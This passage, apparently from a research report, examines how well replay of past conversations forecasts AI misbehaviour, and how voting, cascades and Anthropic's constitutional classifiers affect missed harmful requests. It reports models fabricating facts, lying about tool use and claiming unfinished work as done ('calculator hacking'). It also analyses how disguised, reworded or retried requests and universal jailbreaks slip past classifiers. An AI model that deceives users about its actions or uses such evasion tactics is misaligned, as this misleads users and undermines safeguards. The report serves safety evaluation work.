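Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. The paper's rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using the rates of the previous version, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87. The table shows some of these rates per 100,000 replies.

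| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.4 in use | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

The replay's forecasts were no more accurate overall than the previous version's rates. The replay was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were right, so common behaviours dominate it. The replay did worst relative to the old rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, while extremism hardly affected the result. Williams and colleagues note that many rates barely changed between the two versions,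 which makes the old rates hard to beat. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer in eight.

It did somewhat better against rates that the researchers derived from Challenging Prompts, beating them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation. The original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, had no significant advantage over either alternative.

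The direction of the errors also matters to a developer worried about misses. The forecast was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

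An error like this has two possible sources. The replay may not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works, or users may have started sending different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

(rate in use / forecast) = (rate in use / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / rate on old conversations).

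The last two rates come from replays. The first factor on the right is the error from the test environment, and the second is the effect of the change in traffic. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it.

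That helps routine forecasts, because a company can improve its own test environment more easily than it can predict its users. But the study covered changes in traffic over only a few months, between similar models. Misbehaviour rates also often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, so the researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

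Tools are harder to reproduce when an AI agent edits files or contacts other computers, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. A second model therefore imitated the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. Another model then tried to pick out the real session. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, and 11.6% of the time without that access.

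### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private records can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 versions. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two versions would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

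In a companion study of five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the original conversations took place before that model existed.

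Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours as for the rest. These six mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, and they include lying about tools or about having finished work. The figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, so they probably calculated the two averages differently. Larger errors for these behaviours are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

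Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order was almost the same as in the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is much evidence about severe misses.

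### Forecasts in later safety documents

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the rules on harassment if no other safeguards were running. The card came out at release, so it couldn't include the outcome. Because classifiers also protect the live service, readers can check the estimate only if OpenAI later publishes the real rate for the model alone. OpenAI also warns that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. Its July 2026 safety document for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on forecasts for ChatGPT and for the company's internal use.

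Conventional tests and real use can give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which covers an update to the model, reports that in simulated conversations with difficult users, the share of replies that broke the self-harm rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in trials with real users.

The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, since its designers made it hard on purpose. But the trial may also have been too small to detect the problem. If self-harm violations are as rare in ordinary use as they were for GPT-5.4, at 3.7 per 100,000 replies, a trial would need roughly 200,000 replies from each model to reliably detect a tripling of that rate.

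### The lowest rate that replay can detect

A replay can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations. By the rule of three, a behaviour needs a true rate of about three per 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, assuming that they would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types, they calculated that they would probably find those with rates above 2.9 per 100,000. They found no new types. The only new type they know of in the whole period was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their method would have detected it before release, but it was fairly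 common, so this is weak evidence that the method would detect rarer problems.

These limits are high given how many messages users send. A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur 5,000 times in a billion. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a serious request for help with a weapon, and the new model would answer half of these requests. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a request and about a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply. OpenAI therefore describes replay as an addition to red-teaming and other tests of rare, severe risks, not a replacement for them.

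### Does past traffic represent determined misusers?

Past conversations include some real attempts at misuse. Replaying a dangerous request that an earlier model refused shows whether the new model would also refuse it. Because the request is in the user's own words, it is more realistic than one a researcher invents.

The sample used by Williams and colleagues probably underrepresents people who take care to hide misuse. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all use through the developer interface. Someone planning a serious crime has an obvious reason to refuse that permission or to use one of the excluded routes.

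Replay also can't show how an attacker would respond to the new model. The earlier messages stay fixed and the model writes a single reply, so replay leaves out any later attempt to reword a refused request or build on a partial answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were of overall rates in ordinary traffic, where persistent attackers would make little difference to the average.

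Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. A developer could also replay each risky conversation many times, estimate its miss probability, and extrapolate from the highest estimates. Neither method would help with requests that people have not yet had a reason to make. If a new model is the first that can write a working attack on a power grid, conversations with the old model may include few serious requests for such an attack, because the old model could not have helped.

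## Does reducing the variance reduce severe misses?

Making a safeguard more consistent prevents misses on requests it usually stops, but adds misses on requests it usually lets through. A steadier classifier is no more likely to catch a severe request that scores well below the threshold unless the developer also lowers the threshold. Anthropic's published improvements in protection against weapons misuse came mainly from classifiers that use more context or draw on different signals, and the company did not report whether individual decisions became more consistent.

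### Voting over several runs

A simple way to reduce variance is to run a classifier five times on each request and follow the majority. If each run independently misses the request with probability p, the vote misses it when at least three runs do:

majority miss probability = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A stricter rule blocks the request if any of the five runs flags it. A miss then requires all five runs to fail, which has probability p⁵.

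| | One run | Majority of five | Block if any run flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, usually stopped: chance of a miss | 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Harmful request, usually missed: chance of a miss | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| Harmless request: chance of a false alarm | 1% | 0.001% | 4.9% |

Majority voting makes decisions on both harmful requests more consistent. The chance that two decisions differ falls from 32% to 11% for the request the classifier usually stops, and from 42% to 27% for the one it usually misses. But voting does this by making the more common decision even more common, so the classifier misses the second request more often.

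A majority vote can reduce total misses while increasing misses among disguised requests. Suppose a service receives 900 plainly worded harmful requests, each missed 5% of the time, and 100 disguised ones, each missed 70% of the time. A single run misses 115 requests on average, 70 of them disguised. A majority vote misses about 85, of which about 84 are disguised. If the severe requests are among the disguised ones, voting makes the service more dangerous because it lets more of them through.

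The any-flag rule reduces misses in both groups because it is stricter. It has the same effect as comparing the highest of five scores with the threshold. On a million harmless requests, it raises the number of false alarms from 10,000 to 49,000. Like majority voting, it needs five times the computing.

Steadier scores can still help indirectly, by letting a developer lower the threshold. Suppose harmless requests score 0.30 on average, a disguised harmful request scores 0.48 on average, and both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.533 gives 1% false alarms and misses the disguised request 70% of the time. Averaging five independent scores cuts the standard deviation to 0.045. If the threshold stays the same, the miss rate rises to 88%, but false alarms almost disappear. The developer can therefore lower the threshold to 0.404, which brings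 false alarms back to 1% and cuts the miss rate to about 4.5%.

This example favours averaging because all the harmless requests have the same average score. In practice, many false alarms come from harmless requests that score high on every run. Averaging doesn't separate those from disguised harmful ones, so the threshold can't be lowered as far.

### When the runs are correlated

These calculations also assume that the runs fail independently. If all five runs instead make the same decision half the time and are independent otherwise, any two runs have a correlation of 0.5.

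| Rule and request | Independent runs | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, missed 20% of the time | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| Majority, missed 70% of the time | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Any flag, missed 20% of the time | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
| Any flag, missed 70% of the time | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Any flag, false alarms at 1% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |

For the request missed 20% of the time, the correlation makes an any-flag miss about 300 times as likely. Some classifiers are at the far right of the table because they give the same score every time they run on the same text. Kasa and colleagues found exact matches on every setup they tested when they repeated a text under identical conditions. Running such a classifier five times adds no information beyond the first run. Running it on five rewordings, or using different classifiers, would give more independent results,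 although different safeguards also tend to miss the same hard requests.

### Rechecking only the cases near the threshold

It takes less compute to recompute only the scores where a small disturbance could change the decision. Kasa and colleagues tested this with a film-review classifier. The fast version processed reviews in batches of 32 in the bfloat16 format, and the careful version processed them one at a time in the 32-bit format. They set a threshold of 0.8 and used 547 reviews to choose how close to the threshold a fast score had to be for the careful version to recompute that score.

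On 1,274 other reviews, this policy recomputed 51 scores, or 4%. It found 18 of the 21 cases in which the two versions fell on different sides of 0.8. In the other three, the fast score was too far from the threshold to trigger a recheck. A similar policy for detecting changes in the more likely label found all 44 disagreements, but recomputed 22% of scores. These counts are small. Finding 18 of 21 cases is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 64% to 97%, and the researchers warn that they had too few disagreements to choose the cutoffs reliably.

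Rechecking of this kind restores the decision that the careful version would have made, right or wrong. If a severe request scores 0.10 in both versions, both miss it, and the recheck doesn't correct the error. Rechecking with a stronger model could correct it, but a policy that rechecks only scores between 0.7 and 0.9 would never send that request to the stronger model.

Widening the band far enough to include such requests removes most of the saving, because harmless requests have low scores too. In the three-bin example from the section on calibration, 180 harmful requests were among the 9,000 with the lowest scores. Catching them would require rechecking all 9,000, which is 90% of traffic.

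### Steadier arithmetic and steadier models

Batch-invariant software, which stopped the flips in Kadadekar's rerun, adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, it gave each of the 64 test texts the same score at every batch size. Single texts took almost no extra time to process, but large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. Switching to the software also changed two of the 64 labels in one test, so a developer should treat the switch as an update and check which decisions it changes.

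Removing these flips doesn't necessarily reduce misses. Across the 15 models Kadadekar tested, batching moved more replies towards refusal than towards compliance, so running each request alone would have produced a net 78 more compliant replies. In a separate test of batches that mixed different requests, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction, so running each request alone would have helped there.

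Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make the model itself less sensitive. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths problems and added a penalty whenever its two leading tokens were too close:

penalty = max(0, m − (highest logit − second-highest logit)).

They set m to twice the size of a near-worst disturbance from batching, because one could lower the leading token's score and raise a competing token's score at the same time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced token flips from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%.

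Accuracy on the maths problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and smaller values of m lowered it by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The remaining flips occurred at gaps just as wide as before, because training doesn't change the hardware's rounding. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, so training on ordinary text might do little for refusals.

A more basic safety problem is that the penalty widens the lead of whichever token the model already prefers, so a model that slightly favours starting a harmful answer over starting a refusal will favour the harmful answer more strongly. Training guard models to score paraphrases alike carried a similar risk, because using the average score as the target made them drift towards labelling everything safe.

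### Cascades

In a cascade, a classifier that takes little compute checks everything and passes selected cases to a stronger one that takes more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two thresholds. A probe uses Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

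Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, which suits everyday use better than preventing rare, severe misses.

Like rechecking near the threshold, this design misses any attack that the probe confidently scores as safe, because Flash checks only the inputs the probe is uncertain about. On attacks that another model had disguised, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

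A developer can choose the width of the uncertain band. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested bands that extended 0.05 or 0.15 on either side of the threshold. On four of five tasks, the two bands' F1 scores differed by only a few thousandths. The exception was toxic language, where the threshold was 0.15, so the wider band reached down to zero and sent most texts to the slowest stage. F1 is a poor measure of severe misses, because a handful of them would barely change it.

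If only the second stage can block, and the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful requests while the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, then

cascade miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

The cascade misses anything its first stage misses. But many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, since a flag leads only to another check. The developer can therefore set that stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly all known severe examples.

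### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built its cascade this way. It trains its "constitutional" classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic reports that the first generation raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest to break it found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful questions.

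*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that false alarms were much more common in specialised science. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were limited more by a poor ability to tell harmful text from harmless text than by unsteady scores.

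*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design with three successors. The first, an "exchange" classifier, judges each reply together with the request that prompted it. The second, a two-stage cascade, starts with a smaller classifier that passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The third, the production system, replaces the smaller classifier with a probe that passes on 5.5%, then combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier.

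Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, first design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
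|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the production system needs only about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, since the probe reuses numbers that the assistant has already computed and the newer classifiers need less computation to run.

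The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries in the production system, about a quarter of the first design's 0.019, but that rate comes from a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally robust and the queries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the production system would still occur about 15% of the time. The payments to testers and the protected models also changed between tests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a technique that made it answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Testers found no such technique for the two-stage cascade in its official test either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

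The paper compares the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. The table allows a closer comparison with Anthropic's newer implementation of the first design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Measured against that, false alarms fell only modestly, and the two intermediate systems had even fewer than the production system.

The most relevant result for severe misses is that the probe and the larger classifier tended to rank attacks differently. Combining them stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the result look a little better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. If a classifier confidently misjudges a request, averaging its score with a different classifier's can raise it, but averaging repeated runs of the same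 classifier can't. In a cascade, this works only if the probe passes the request on to the larger classifier.

Anthropic's later changes to Claude Fable 5 also moved or redrew the boundary. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, which the stricter cybersecurity classifier blocks in over 99% of cases. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained biology classifier cut biology-related transfers to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous content, but published no miss rate.

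### Does unpredictability deter misuse?

Some variance might be useful if it makes a system unreliable for criminals. They can't depend on a system that blocks the same request four times out of five, and they can't easily tell whether an attempt failed because the approach was wrong or by chance. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity partly reflects this, because it gives a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries a lower score for ease of use than one that works on the first or second try.

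But a user can often try again. Suppose a harmful project needs ten answers, and the system lets each request through on 20% of tries. The chance of getting all ten on the first attempt is about one in ten million, but a user who repeats each request until it works needs 50 tries in total, on average. If the system instead always allowed 20% of such requests and always blocked the rest, repeating them would not help, and the chance that all ten were allowed would stay at about one in ten million.

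This advantage of consistency disappears if rewording a request is as easy as repeating it. When every new wording has a fresh 20% chance, the user again needs about 50 tries, even if the system always treats the same wording the same way. Removing the noise between identical runs therefore does little against a persistent user unless decisions are also consistent across wordings. A wording that always works is also easier to share and reuse, although it is easier for the company to reproduce and fix.

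The case for unpredictability is even weaker for harms that need only one reply, because a single success is enough. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating, even if the technique is unreliable, when one of its outputs is severe enough on its own, such as a critical flaw in widely used software.

Unpredictability does offer protection if failed tries are penalized. Suppose a company bans an account after three blocked requests. A user whose request has a 1% chance of getting through per try then has a 3% chance of success, compared with 63% for someone who can make 100 tries. Someone with 100 accounts would still have a 95% chance, if the tries are independent and the company doesn't connect the accounts.

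Companies can also charge for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company bills for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to blocks for biology, frontier language model development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, where legitimate users would more often have to pay for the classifier's mistakes.
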